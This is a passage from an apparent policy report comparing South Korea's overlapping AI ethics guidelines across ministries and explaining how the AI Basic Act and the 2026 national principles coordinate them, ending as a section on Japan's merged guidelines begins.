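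MSIT wanted every member of society to comply voluntarily. Park and colleagues find the requirements fairly conventional, close to what public and private bodies around the world had already published. In their view, the document stood out for its stated aim of "creating a self-regulatory environment in the industrial and economic sectors". It was also meant to avoid holding back research or burdening companies unfairly. Park and colleagues call this a "promote-first, regulate-later" approach and see it throughout Korean AI policy.

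Sources differ on whose standards these are. Park and colleagues describe them as the joint work of all ministries, but the OECD's *Human-Centered National Guidelines for AI Ethics*, an entry in its database of national policies, lists MSIT alone as the responsible body. Other agencies have taken both views. In 2025 the KCC cited the standards as a government-wide text, while Financial News' *Government Establishes Six Principles of AI Ethics for the Public Sector* (2025) explained the interior ministry's new principles by saying that MSIT and other ministries already had guidelines for their own fields. An agency that sees the 2020 standards as MSIT's rather than its own has a reason to write new ones instead of building on them.

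The follow-up was also voluntary. A May 2021 strategy included plans for ethics education, a public forum and checklists for researchers, developers and users to evaluate themselves. MSIT and KISDI produced the "AI Ethics Self-Checklists" two years later, according to DLA Piper.

### Advice for particular fields

The privacy authority, PIPC, writes a different kind of guidance because it enforces a statute. It issued a self-checklist on AI and personal data in 2021. Its August 2025 guidelines on generative AI are meant to clarify firms' legal responsibilities and spread good practice throughout a system's life, according to Morrison Foerster. The guidelines on AI in hiring that PIPC announced in 2024 were intended for both state and private employers, The Korea Times reported. Several other Korean texts cover only the public sector or only the private sector.

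The law behind this guidance has also become stricter. Since 15 March 2024, people have been able to refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or to demand an explanation of it. Two months later, PIPC published a draft notice on how organisations should handle refusals, explanations and requests for review, according to the law firm Hwawoo. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool without any human involvement could use these rights, but one rejected by a recruiter who had looked at the tool's ranking probably could not, because a person would have made the decision.

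The Financial Services Commission has its own AI guidelines for finance, which Morrison Foerster describes as a high-level framework for making AI systems reliable, transparent and trustworthy. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants therefore has at least two sets of guidance to read besides the general standards, one about the financial system and one about personal data. The two sets overlap but duplicate little, because the agencies have different concerns.

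The case for duplication is stronger with the industry ministry. *Korea issues first AI ethics checklist* (Lee, 2024) reports that the ministry's standards agency issued what it called the first national standard on using AI ethically. The standard is a checklist of ethical issues in collecting data, designing AI and offering it to customers, and it is meant for developers, providers and users. In 2020, MSIT had promised checklists for the same three groups. A developer that followed both ministries' guidance would review its own ethics twice, using separate lists from ministries that both want its industry to grow. How much of the work would be repeated depends on how many of the questions match.

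### The Human Rights Commission asks for more

The National Human Rights Commission had doubts about Korean AI policy before it wrote any guidelines. In 2020 it told the National Assembly that laws promoting AI should also protect human rights, because the technology could bring discrimination and surveillance, according to Park in *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation*. The bill that prompted this opinion lapsed in May 2020, along with that parliament's other AI bills.

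On 17 May 2022 the Commission announced its own guidelines. Several of the items Cho lists overlap with the 2020 standards, including human dignity, individual autonomy and diversity, transparency, and a ban on discrimination. The Commission added a duty to explain and a right to self-determination. It also included two practical measures: human rights impact assessments, which examine how a system could affect people's rights, and laws and institutions that would grade AI by risk. It argued that people affected by AI have no guaranteed chance to comment on its introduction or take part in decisions about its use.

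The National Human Rights Commission of Korea's *Annual Report 2022* cites Articles 19 and 25 of the commission's founding act as the legal basis for such advice. These articles let the commission recommend improvements to laws, policies and practices. The commission made 472 policy recommendations between 2001 and the end of 2022, and it counted the AI guidelines among its key decisions of 2022.

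The Commission asked the prime minister to coordinate the ministries so that they based their AI policies on the guidelines, and to have laws passed or amended accordingly. It asked the heads of five agencies (MSIT, PIPC, the KCC, the Fair Trade Commission and the Financial Services Commission) to revise the laws in their fields and to supervise compliance by public institutions and private companies. The interior ministry was not among the five, although it supports the use of AI across the public administration, so the Commission's advice on public institutions could reach it only through the prime minister.

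### Two more sets in 2025

The KCC addressed AI again on 28 February 2025 with a guideline on protecting users of generative AI, which took effect a month later. It is for companies that develop generative models or build services on them. Its four principles are human dignity under human control, explanations that users can understand, safety, and avoidance of discriminatory or unfair results.

The guideline then covers six areas of practice in much more concrete terms. Providers should tell users that AI produced the output, give them an easy way to report biased answers, and have a procedure for handling the reports. They should also name a person or unit to oversee the use of customers' data for training. But much of the wording is soft. Developers "make efforts" to reduce bias as far as is technically feasible, and providers may choose how to disclose AI-generated output.

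The guideline has a long appendix of examples from existing services, with the companies' names replaced by letters. In the examples on protecting young users, one company admits only verified adults of 19 and over, and several others admit anyone from 14, in some cases with a parent's consent. The KCC's stated purpose is to share good practice with companies that enter the market later, and it does not pick one approach as correct.

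This method makes it hard to tell who influenced whom. Park and colleagues point to similarities between Korean companies' internal rules and government guidance as a sign that the government influenced industry. But the KCC took material from companies, and Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, published an algorithm ethics charter in January 2018, almost three years before the 2020 standards. Some of the similarities probably come from officials copying firms.

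The KCC's advice overlaps directly with PIPC's on one subject, the use of users' conversations to train models. In its main text, the KCC asks providers that do this to announce it in advance and let users consent or refuse. Its examples also allow for a provider that only notifies users, "within the scope permitted by current law". To find out what current law permits, the provider has to consult PIPC, the privacy authority. A company could follow both agencies' advice by offering users a real choice, but one that read only the KCC's examples might think a notice was enough.

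Chang and colleagues summarise a draft guide that the interior ministry circulated in April 2021 for officials who buy or build AI. The draft called for an ethics review at the planning stage, performance checks during development and monitoring once the system was in use. It also acknowledged that officials had trouble choosing vendors and inspecting their work because there was no common standard for measuring AI performance. The ministry had still not adopted the guide at the end of 2024. When the researchers asked why, it told them that it was preparing a public-sector AI strategy and would write guidelines to fit.

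In November 2025 the ministry announced six principles for the public sector: public interest, transparency, safety, fairness, accountability and privacy protection. Financial News reports that they come with more than 90 checklist items. They are written for employees of central and local government, public institutions and local public corporations, who are to assess their own use of AI and receive feedback on the results. The ministry argued that public services need their own principles because they affect citizens' daily lives so directly. It still wanted comments from officials and academics before finalizing the text.

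### The same words and different demands

The table compares the main documents. None creates a new legal right for people harmed by AI, so the last column lists whatever else each document, or the law behind it, offers them.

| Issuer and year | Values listed | Addressed to | Method | Remedy for people harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSIT and partners, 2018 | Publicness, accountability, controllability, transparency | Developers, providers, users | Voluntary ethics | None beyond existing law |
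| KCC, 2019 and 2025 | Seven principles in 2019; in 2025 dignity and human control, explanation, safety, non-discrimination | In 2025, developers and providers of generative AI | Self-regulation, with examples from companies | Reporting the problem to the provider |
| All ministries, led by MSIT, 2020 | Three principles and ten requirements, from human rights to transparency | All members of society | Self-regulation, later with self-checklists | None beyond existing law |
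| PIPC, 2021 to 2025 | Lawful and safe use of personal data | Organisations that process personal data | Self-checks and explanations of a binding statute | Statutory rights, including refusal or explanation of some automated decisions |
| Financial Services Commission | Reliability, transparency, trustworthiness | The financial sector | A high-level framework | None beyond existing law |
| Human Rights Commission, 2022 | Dignity, autonomy, diversity, transparency, self-determination, non-discrimination | The prime minister and five agencies, and through them public institutions and firms | Impact assessment, legislation, official supervision | A proposed duty to explain |
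| Interior ministry, 2025 | Public interest, transparency, safety, fairness, accountability, privacy | Public employees | Self-assessment with more than 90 items | None beyond existing law |

Transparency appears in nearly every row, but its meaning varies. The 2020 standards treat it as a quality that everyone should aim for. The KCC asks providers for basic information on how their systems reach decisions, but only as far as this does not harm a business's legitimate interests. The Human Rights Commission wants an obligation to explain. The privacy statute lets affected people demand an explanation, but only of fully automated decisions. If an applicant asks the maker of a hiring tool why it ranked her low, she could get a full answer, a general leaflet or nothing, and the company could honestly call any of these transparent under at least one of the texts.

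The 2020 standards and the Commission's advice differ most on who checks a firm's work. Under the standards, the company chooses how to test its own tool for bias. If adopted, the Commission's advice would require an assessment of the tool's effect on human rights, stricter legal rules for riskier tools, and supervision by an agency.

A company can still follow both documents. Nothing in the 2020 standards stops it from carrying out a human rights assessment, and a cautious firm could treat the Commission's guidelines as the more demanding version of the same advice. The government's position is harder, since it can hardly leave an industry to regulate itself and also legislate for it on the Commission's terms. The two documents therefore conflict mainly in what they advise the state to do, which leaves firms uncertain about which rules will come next.

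### Measuring the overlap

The Jaccard index measures how far two lists agree. It is the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across both lists, so it is 0 percent for lists with nothing in common and 100 percent for identical ones.

The ten requirements of 2020 and the interior ministry's six principles of 2025 both include privacy, accountability, safety and transparency. "Publicness" on the older list and "public interest" on the newer one look like the same idea in different English. Counting them as a match, the lists share five of their 11 distinct items (10 + 6 − 5), or about 45 percent.

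That leaves "diversity", which is only on the 2020 list, and "fairness", which is only on the 2025 list. If they are the same item, the lists share six of ten distinct items, and the overlap rises by almost 15 percentage points to 60 percent.

There are good reasons to treat diversity and fairness as the same principle. Han describes the diversity requirement as a way to reduce bias and discrimination, which is what fairness usually means in a hiring tool, and the OECD lists the 2020 standards under "human-centred values and fairness" in its database. But diversity can also mean showing users a range of views. In its guideline, the KCC raises the concern that a chatbot gives one answer where a search engine would give a list, so its users see fewer points of view. This could happen even if the chatbot treated every user equally.

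A strict reader who also treats publicness and public interest as different would count four shared items out of twelve, or 33 percent. The plausible range is therefore a third to three fifths.

A difference in length between the lists also lowers the index's maximum, which is 60 percent when one list has ten items and the other has six. By the generous count, which reaches that maximum, all six of the interior ministry's principles were already in the 2020 standards. The ministry's list omits human rights, non-infringement, solidarity and data management. The absence of human rights is a little surprising because the interior minister presented the principles as a way to protect citizens' fundamental rights.

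Counting names does not measure differences in what people have to do. The interior ministry's checklist is the part that takes up officials' time, but the 2020 standards and the 2025 principles would score the same if the ministry had never published it.

### How the government answered the 2022 recommendations

Under the Human Rights Commission's founding act, the head of an agency that receives a recommendation has 90 days to send back a plan for carrying it out, or must explain why the agency will not. For the AI guidelines, that period ended around August 2022. Press coverage does not make clear whether the prime minister and the five agency heads each accepted the guidelines, accepted them in part or did not reply, but their later actions are easier to establish.

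Under the advice, the prime minister was supposed to get the ministries to use a single set of principles. Three years later, the Korea Communications Commission (KCC) and the interior ministry were still publishing separate sets, which suggests that this part of the advice had little effect.

The KCC's response looks most like neglect. Its 2025 guideline lists as sources its own 2019 principles, the 2020 standards, and recommendations on AI from the OECD and UNESCO. The list omits the Human Rights Commission's guidelines, although the Commission had sent them to five people, including the KCC's chairperson. The 2025 guideline's first principle concerns human dignity, as the Commission would have wished, but dignity was already the first principle of the 2020 standards.

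The rules in PIPC's field moved closer to what the Commission had asked for. The right to an explanation of automated decisions resembles the duty to explain that the Commission recommended, and it took effect less than two years after the recommendation. The timing does not prove that one led to the other, since a privacy authority has its own reasons to want such a right. Chang and colleagues point out that the right does not cover fully automated decisions that public authorities make under the general law on administration, which is a large gap. The reported justification is that people can already challenge official decisions through ordinary administrative procedure and in court.

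MSIT's record is mixed. In September 2022, four months after the recommendation, the government announced that it would propose a framework act on AI. The announcement was part of a digital strategy based on private-sector initiative and innovation, so the Commission may not have been the main reason for it. MSIT published its voluntary self-checklists in 2023. The government also drew up a Digital Bill of Rights, but its official commentary leaves specific legal changes to the responsible ministries, after further research and public discussion.

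Park and colleagues cite the Commission's July 2023 decision among the criticisms of proposals that aimed to prevent the risks of AI but tolerated them in practice, either by regulating only after the event or by leaving out penalties. The later AI Basic Act gave the Commission a law and an impact assessment, but only a softly worded duty to carry out the assessment. This suggests that the government accepted the idea of legislation but resisted the stricter parts of what the Commission wanted.

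### What scholars and civil society made of it

Park and colleagues conclude that trying to promote AI and make it safe at the same time has caused confusion and, in some cases, "incongruity". They apply that word to policy goals and bills in parliament, and do not claim that the agencies' guidelines contradict one another. Their best examples are three bills. The first, from July 2021, devoted nearly three quarters of its length to developing and using AI, and required developers only to "endeavour" to make their systems trustworthy. The second, four months later, imposed specific duties on companies and gave users rights against high-risk AI, a category that included hiring. The third, from 2023, combined bans and criminal penalties with a clause that favoured permitting AI first and regulating it afterwards.

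The third bill is the most telling of the three because it contradicts itself, a problem that coordination between agencies would not have removed. Park and colleagues attribute the tension to a changing understanding of how AI can help and harm people, especially after a scandal over a chatbot called Lee Luda, rather than to a change of political leadership. Their explanation also fits the guidelines fairly well, although they do not apply it there. MSIT and the Human Rights Commission knew of each other's work and used much of the same vocabulary, but they gave the government different advice because they had different priorities.

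Consumer and civic groups objected to the direction of policy more than to the number of documents. In November 2020, the same month MSIT released its draft standards, the Consumers Union of Korea published a bill of rights for the age of AI with eight principles. Seven of them, such as fairness, transparency and accountability, would fit on almost any official list. The eighth was relief for people who suffer damage, which none of the ten requirements mentions. In May 2021, 120 civic groups called on the government and the National Assembly for policies and laws that would guarantee human rights, safety and democracy.

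Chang and colleagues complained instead of too little guidance for the government's own use of AI. Officials lacked adequate principles and procedures for developing or buying systems, and nobody kept a full record of which systems were in use. One set of rules for online public services told agencies only to "strive" to guarantee people's rights to refuse a service, object to it or demand an explanation. Chang and colleagues think this matters more in government than in business, because a citizen who dislikes a public agency's AI cannot switch to another provider. They wanted a public register of AI systems and human rights impact assessments. The interior ministry's six principles, published nine months after their report, answer part of the criticism by giving officials a checklist of questions to work through. As announced, though, the checklist relies on officials assessing themselves.

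Park and colleagues report a serious argument for a lighter approach, which is that a law sorting AI into prohibited and high-risk types without enough evidence could regulate some uses too heavily and others too lightly. In the years before the 2020 standards, policymakers also feared that acting early would stifle innovation. The choice of approach therefore depends largely on how much evidence of harm a government should wait for. The 2020 standards did little to produce such evidence because they left firms to regulate themselves, whereas the impact assessments that the Commission wanted would have produced some.

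## How the AI Basic Act arranges South Korea's agencies

South Korea's AI Basic Act connects the agencies that deal with AI without merging them or taking AI out of their remits. The privacy authority, the communications regulator, the Human Rights Commission and the ministries all kept their own statutes and remained free to publish guidance. The Act links them through a rule on which law applies when two could, a presidential council whose recommendations ministries must plan for, a legal basis for one set of national ethics principles, and provisions that let a firm's work under one law count under another.

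### From nineteen bills to one act

Members of the National Assembly elected in 2024 introduced 19 bills on AI. Twelve came from the opposition, five from the ruling party and two from both jointly, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). The Assembly merged all 19 into one bill and passed it on 26 December 2024. The Act became law on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026.

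Because the Act merged so many bills, it was unlikely to have a single aim. Article 1 lists human rights and dignity, quality of life and national competitiveness, according to the translation by the Georgetown research centre CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). But lawmakers estimate that 80 to 90 percent of the Act promotes industry, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), an analysis for the Stimson Center in Washington.

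The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) gained the most from the Act, including the job of writing the decree and the guidelines. When the Act passed, MSIT presented it as support for research, training data and data centres as well as a foundation for trust (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2024). In April 2025 the minister repeated that the government wanted to keep regulation to a minimum, according to the International Trade Administration.

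The Human Rights Commission had been asking for stronger protection in AI legislation since 2020, and it continued to object after the Act passed. Lee reports that the commission warned the decree was too unclear and would probably leave gaps and loopholes. The privacy authority and the communications regulator also continued to publish guidance. The regulator issued its guideline on generative AI two months after the vote, and the privacy authority issued one in August 2025, five months before the Act took effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* discusses aligning MSIT with the privacy authority as one of the remaining challenges.

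MSIT had planned to release a draft of the decree by the end of June 2025 but released it on 8 September, and the formal 40-day comment period began on 12 November. By then the ministry was promising at least a year without fines, and one lawmaker had proposed delaying the Act's implementation until January 2029.

The Assembly voted to amend the Act on 30 December 2025, before it had come into force. MLex's *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* reports that the amendments wrote the reorganisation of the presidential council into the statute. That part took effect with the Act on 22 January 2026. The rest, including measures to encourage public bodies to adopt AI, was due to follow on 21 July, according to Shin & Kim. MSIT has also opened a forum where industry, academics and civil society can discuss further refinements, as MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic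 Act changes* reports.

### Which law applies

Article 5 makes the AI Basic Act the general law on AI, which applies unless another statute has a special provision (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). The privacy statute therefore keeps its own rules on automated decisions, and the medical device laws keep theirs.

Under the same article, lawmakers who write or amend other AI statutes should make them fit the Act's purpose. This probably constrains them very little. The purpose includes both rights and competitiveness, so sponsors of either a strict or a permissive bill could claim to follow it. A later Assembly could also pass a law that ignored the instruction.

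Article 5 covers statutes, not guidance. If the privacy authority and MSIT give a firm different advice about the same hiring tool, the article helps only if the disagreement comes from their statutes. Otherwise, the firm has two non-binding documents and no rule for choosing between them.

Overlapping statutes can work well together, as they do for sexually explicit deepfakes. Lee points out that the AI Basic Act requires a label on AI-generated content, while a separate law on sexual violence allows up to five years in prison for making such images with intent to distribute them. The two laws cover the same image but impose different requirements, and nobody has to do the same work twice. Lee wants lower-level rules to refer to existing laws, and fears a "patchwork" like that of American state laws if they don't.

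### What the council can ask of a ministry

Articles 7 and 8 set up the council under the president and define its functions. In September 2025 a presidential decree expanded it, renamed it the National AI Strategy Committee and gave it a new secretariat, according to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. ITIF describes the council as the highest decision-making body on AI across the ministries. Eight subcommittees, on subjects from data to defence, each help review and align the government's AI budget, which rose from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion for 2026.

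Much of the routine coordination happens one level down, among the ministries' chief AI officers, who hold vice-minister rank and meet under the president's senior secretary for AI. According to the national action plan that the council and MSIT published in February 2026, these officers discussed its draft, which followed about a hundred meetings in three months. The final version contains 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations. It also serves as the 2026 to 2028 master plan, which Article 6 requires every three years.

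Under Article 8, the council can recommend that a ministry change a law or system, or express an opinion that it should. The ministry must then draw up a plan for the improvement. It is much less clear whether the ministry must also carry out the change on the council's terms, since the duty is to plan. A reluctant ministry could plan slowly or choose a narrow version of the change.

Article 27, the provision aimed directly at guidance, has a weaker mechanism. When a central agency or local government makes or revises a standard on AI ethics, under whatever name, the science minister may issue a recommendation or opinion on whether it is consistent with the national principles. The minister cannot veto or suspend the standard, and the article does not require the issuing body to reply.

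| Who comments | Legal basis | What the other agency must do |
|---|---|---|
| The presidential council | Article 8 of the AI Basic Act | Draw up a plan for the improvement |
| The Human Rights Commission | Its founding act | Send a plan within 90 days or explain its refusal |
| The science minister | Article 27 of the AI Basic Act | Nothing that the article specifies |

The science minister, who is in charge of the national principles, has less formal power over other agencies' guidance than the Human Rights Commission has, but may have more in practice. The minister is also a deputy prime minister and, if an agency ignored the minister's opinion, could try to persuade the council to take up the matter. A recommendation from the council would oblige the agency to produce a plan.

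The power applies only when an agency makes or revises a standard. Guidelines that predate the Act, such as the communications regulator's 2025 guideline, can stay as they are until their issuers decide to revise them.

### Counting one law's work under another

Article 34 sets out the duties of operators of high-impact AI and contains the Act's main rule of deemed compliance. If an operator has taken equivalent measures under another law, the Act treats it as having taken the measures in Article 34. The presidential decree limits this rule to cases listed in an annex, so a firm cannot decide for itself that two duties are equivalent.

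MSIT's operator guideline shows why closeness is a poor test. The ministry compares Article 34 with several older statutes and finds its risk management duties very similar to the duties in the privacy statute, which include taking security measures and appointing a privacy officer. But the privacy statute is about harm to personal data, and a hiring tool could keep every applicant's file secure and still rank women lower than men. The law on information networks also requires a chief information security officer, who is usually a security specialist, whereas MSIT wants the people who manage AI risk to understand ethics, law and social science too.

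The rule covers measures taken under other laws, so following another agency's non-binding guidance does not qualify by itself. A bank that has carefully followed the financial authority's AI guidelines may have already done most of the work Article 34 requires, but it would still have to show this under the Act.

The decree has a separate rule for firms in the same supply chain. Suppose our company supplies its hiring tool to a recruitment website, which offers it to employers. If the company has already arranged risk management, explanations and user protection, the website counts as having done so too. The website must still arrange its own human oversight and keep its own records. It can ask the company for the documents it needs, but the company only has to "endeavour" to cooperate.

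The website loses this benefit if it makes a significant change to the tool, such as giving it a clearly different purpose. According to MSIT, a firm that builds a general-purpose language model into its own hiring system also counts as a developer of high-impact AI, and so has the full set of duties. This rule prevents a good deal of repeated work between firms, but not between agencies.

The arrangement is looser for impact assessments. MSIT's assessment guideline lets operators use the results of other assessments as evidence if those assessments have already examined a product's effect on fundamental rights. These include assessments under the European Union's AI Act and work done to some international standards. But the ministry has put off deciding what it will recognise and by what procedure, so for now firms have no assurance that an earlier assessment will replace the Korean one.

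### A hiring tool and a loan model

The company with the hiring tool first has to decide for itself whether the tool is high-impact AI, though it can ask the science minister if it is unsure. A tool that ranks applicants probably qualifies, while one that only arranges interview times might not.

The assessment guideline reproduces the procedure from the draft decree. The minister has 30 days to answer and may take another 30. The company then has 10 days to object, and a second answer is due within 30 days of the objection, so a disputed case could last about 100 days. The minister may consult other agencies but does not have to, which is the weakest form of consultation in Freeman and Rossi's scheme. The Human Rights Commission, which investigates discrimination, has no guaranteed part in deciding whether a hiring tool is high-impact.

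Next, the company has to work out who owes which duties. In MSIT's example from education, the firm that sells a pupil assessment service is the operator, the school is a user and the pupil is an affected person. By the same reasoning, our company is an operator, the employer is a user and the job applicant is an affected person. The Act does not regulate users, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), but the employer still has duties under privacy law because it handles the applicants' data. In hiring, the duties under the two statutes therefore fall largely on different organisations.

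This division leaves a gap because the Act requires the company to tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact AI, and here the user is the employer. An applicant who wants to know whether software ranked her has to rely on privacy law or the employer's goodwill.

In lending, several sets of duties under the Act can apply to one firm at once. Shin & Kim gives the example of a firm that develops generative AI and uses it to provide loan screening. The firm is both a developer and a deployer, and it provides both generative and high-impact AI. If training the system took at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a further article on safety might apply too. A bank in this position would also have to follow privacy law, and it would have the Financial Services Commission's guidelines to consider.

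The table shows which parts of the work the bank, or a similar operator, can share.

| Task | AI Basic Act | Privacy law | What can be shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell users that the product runs on high-impact AI | Tell people the required details when collecting their data | One screen can hold both notices, but each needs its own content |
| Risk management | Cover risks to life, safety and fundamental rights | Protect personal data and appoint a privacy officer | Staff and security records, but not the analysis of bias |
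| Explanation | Plan how to explain results and the main criteria | Answer people who ask about a fully automated decision | The technical account of the model, but not the answers to individuals |
| Impact assessment by a private firm | Endeavour to assess effects on fundamental rights | The duty to assess applies to public institutions | There is normally only one assessment to do |
| Impact assessment by a public body that offers an AI service | Endeavour to assess effects on fundamental rights | Assess effects on privacy | Evidence on privacy, but not on other rights |

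Shin & Kim suggests a single checklist, somewhat like the shared screen, for a different kind of service that uses AI to transform material its users submit. The checklist would cover both the label for AI output and the notice about personal data.

Real duplication can arise in the bottom row. Suppose a public agency runs a hiring service for other agencies. Its privacy assessment should already have looked for excessive data collection, use of the data for other purposes and inadequate consent, all of which MSIT also lists as hiring risks. The AI assessment can draw on that work, but it must also look for biased training data and for proxies, which are seemingly neutral facts, such as a home address, that stand in for a trait like income. It must also consider the freedom to choose an occupation, because a biased system could shut some people out of a line of work.

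MSIT expects the problem to grow if compulsory privacy assessments are ever extended to private firms. It thinks the AI assessment should then accept the privacy results and add only what is missing, as the European Union's AI Act already provides. This is sensible, but so far it is only a statement of intent in a guideline. MSIT sees little risk of duplication in medicine, because the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety, not the firm, assesses how digital medical products affect public health and society. A medical AI firm might still have to supply information for the ministry's assessment while carrying out its own AI assessment.

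### The national principles of August 2026

MSIT and its research institute, KISDI, released a draft of new national ethics principles on 28 May 2026. According to the news site Digital Today, they wanted to address the concern that ministries and sectors had accumulated so many separate guidelines that it was unclear how they related to each other, which could confuse people trying to apply them.

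A nine-member advisory committee and an eight-member working group prepared the draft AI ethics principles over about five months. The ministry then took comments from industry, civil society, academics and other ministries until 8 July. It collected 153 opinions, and ministers approved the final version at a meeting before the government announced it on 24 August, according to Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles*.

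The final version has three values, like the May draft, and seven principles instead of six. The drafters made sustainability a value instead of a principle. They dropped the value "trustworthiness of technology" and moved much of its content into a principle of reliability. They also changed "human autonomy" to "human-centredness" and added a principle of accountability. Under that principle, people who develop, provide or use AI should establish who is responsible when something goes wrong and make sure victims get real relief, as consumer groups had asked in 2020.

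The new national list is closer to the interior ministry's 2025 list of six principles for its sector than to the government's 2020 standards. Those first two lists contain eight distinct items between them and share five, a Jaccard index of about 63 percent. The new list's index with the 2020 standards is 31 to 42 percent, depending on whether "diversity" and "fairness" count as the same item. Part of the difference comes from the length of the 2020 list, and the comparison does not show who copied whom.

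The government adopted the principles under Article 27 of the Act in the name of all the ministries concerned, so agencies should find it harder to dismiss them as MSIT's own, as they could with the 2020 standards. The government states in the principles that they apply to the whole of society and that ethical standards and guidelines in each field are to build on them. It also describes them as voluntary norms without legal force that do not replace any law. An annex sets out roles for providers, users and the government, with a warning not to read it as adding new duties.

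The claim about sector guidelines therefore depends mostly on other agencies' willingness to cooperate and on the opinions the science minister may offer. The text does not withdraw any existing guideline or explain what should happen to one that differs from it. The communications regulator's principles and the interior ministry's checklist remain in use alongside it.

The government also chose not to rank the principles. It accepts that they may conflict in a particular case and advises the people involved to find a balance together. The hiring tool is likely to raise such a conflict. To check whether the tool treats disabled applicants fairly, the company needs to know which applicants are disabled, but under the privacy principle it should handle only the personal data it needs. The Human Rights Commission could cite the fairness principle in favour of collecting the information, and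 the privacy authority could cite the privacy principle against it. The company would then have opposite advice from two agencies that were both following the national text.

Leaving the principles unranked is defensible because a fixed ranking would probably be wrong for some uses. Privacy, for example, may deserve more weight in a chatbot for teenagers than in a system that detects failing brakes. But somebody has to settle the order for each use, and a small company is badly placed to do it alone, so the promised sector guidance matters more than the principles themselves. MSIT plans explanatory guides with cases, self-checklists for particular sectors and teaching materials, while the annex leaves detailed standards for each field to the ministries concerned.

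Korean experts and firms were mostly unexcited about the principles. Lee reported in The Korea Times that Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre on AI policy at Gachon University, wanted industries and companies to write more concrete codes for their own services. An industry official thought the principles would have little practical effect because they described "things that we obviously need to do anyway".

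Kakao, the messaging company, took the principles more seriously. At a seminar on 14 August, its AI safety leader, Kim Kyung-hoon, objected to including training data disclosure under transparency. Lawmakers had not yet settled that question, and Kim feared that the principles would influence their decision, according to Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released*. The final transparency principle does not mention training data, but the annex does. It includes a request that providers give necessary information about the source and use of copyrighted and other protected material.

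Kakao's worry seems justified. An MSIT official told the same seminar that no further regulation would be needed if people followed the principles properly, but a member of the Assembly promised to support the principles with legislation. The industry official may be right that most of the principles change nothing now, but a company can still care a great deal about the few that concern unsettled law.

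Readers still need a list of who has issued what. Since the Act took effect, MSIT has added its own guidance on how to recognise high-impact AI, what operators must do and how to assess a product's effects. It wrote the guide to recognising high-impact AI with the National Information Society Agency, and KISDI is to advise firms on assessments. The prime minister also announced zero tolerance for deepfakes and disinformation in the June 2026 local elections, a subject that both election law and the Act's labelling rules cover.

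### Whether the council is a "master regulator"

ITIF supports having the council set a single national AI strategy and decide where public money goes, because otherwise ministries scatter funds across unrelated projects. It objects to giving the same body power over regulation. The health ministry understands medical AI, the financial authority algorithmic trading, and the transport ministry self-driving cars. If a general council tells each of them how to change its rules, ITIF expects the results to be too rigid for safe products and too weak for dangerous ones. It calls the council a "de facto master regulator" and wants the Assembly to remove the council's power to dictate regulatory changes.

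Article 8 requires a ministry to plan but leaves it to write the rule, so "dictate" is too strong a word. ITIF's criticism applies better to Article 34, which lets the council add to the safety measures that every operator of high-impact AI must take. Such a measure could apply to both a hospital and a bank. The slow creation of supporting bodies also lends some weight to the worry about expertise. The Act provides for an AI Policy Center to analyse the effects of AI and forecast what laws the country will need, but the government had not set one up by July 2026, according to Lee's Stimson analysis.

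The council's control over spending may matter more than either article. A ministry that hopes for a share of the 10.1 trillion won has a reason to accept the council's views on regulation, even when it could legally resist them. ITIF's amendment would leave that control intact, so it might change less than ITIF hopes.

The case for central direction comes from the years before the Act, when nobody had both the authority and the desire to make the agencies agree on one set of principles. The council could be the arbiter that Freeman and Rossi think serious disputes need. It could settle disputes without knowing more about medicine than the health ministry. For example, it could decide which of two definitions of discrimination the government should use and let each ministry work out how to test for it. ITIF's argument is convincing against a council that writes technical rules, but much less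 so against one that settles disputes. Taking away the council's say over regulation would weaken its ability to do either.

Rights groups object instead that the Act protects people too little, whoever coordinates it. It bans no AI practices, and its small fines are suspended during the grace period. Human rights lawyers note that it does little for victims of impersonation or fraud. When xAI's chatbot Grok was turning ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones in January 2026, the Act's only remedy was a watermark requirement, with a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for leaving the watermark out.

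ITIF and the critics whom Lee describes come from different sides, but both want the Act to regulate outcomes rather than process. ITIF would replace the self-assessments and paperwork for high-impact AI with measurable results that each ministry would set for its own sector, and the other critics also want more use of sector expertise. ITIF and Lee differ over enforcement. ITIF asked for a grace period and for penalties in proportion to the harm, while Lee would phase in enforcement and raise the maximum fine. The European Union's maximum is 35 million euros.

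Rights groups also have reason to be wary of the council as an arbiter. Its action plan aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers and lists regulatory innovation among its twelve fields of work. If the Human Rights Commission wanted compulsory bias tests for hiring tools and MSIT thought they would hold the industry back, the council would be best placed to settle the dispute, but the president set it up to help South Korea get ahead in AI.

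## How Japan merged its ministries' AI guidelines

In April 2024, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which regulates telecommunications, and its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) replaced three separate sets of AI guidelines with a single joint text. They did this without a statute, and went further than South Korea, which later used a statute to link its agencies' documents but left them in place. Other Japanese agencies kept their own guidance, and Japan has published much more guidance since.

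### The documents before the merger

MIC was first, proposing principles for AI development at a G7 ministers' meeting in 2016 and publishing draft guidelines on AI research and development the next year. Three more documents from three different offices followed in less than five years, according to a timeline in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* by 飯野 (2024), a METI official.

| Document | Issuer | Mainly for | What it repeated |
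|---|---|---|---|
| AI R&D Guidelines, July 2017 | MIC | Developers, and other governments discussing common rules | Little, as the first of the four |
| Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, March 2019 | Cabinet Office | Society as a whole, including the government | Privacy, security, transparency and accountability, all on MIC's list |
| AI Utilization Guidelines, August 2019 | MIC | Those who provide or use AI services | Most of MIC's own 2017 list, from the user's side |
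| Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles, 2021, revised January 2022 | METI | Companies that develop or run AI systems | The Cabinet Office's principles, with steps for putting them into practice |

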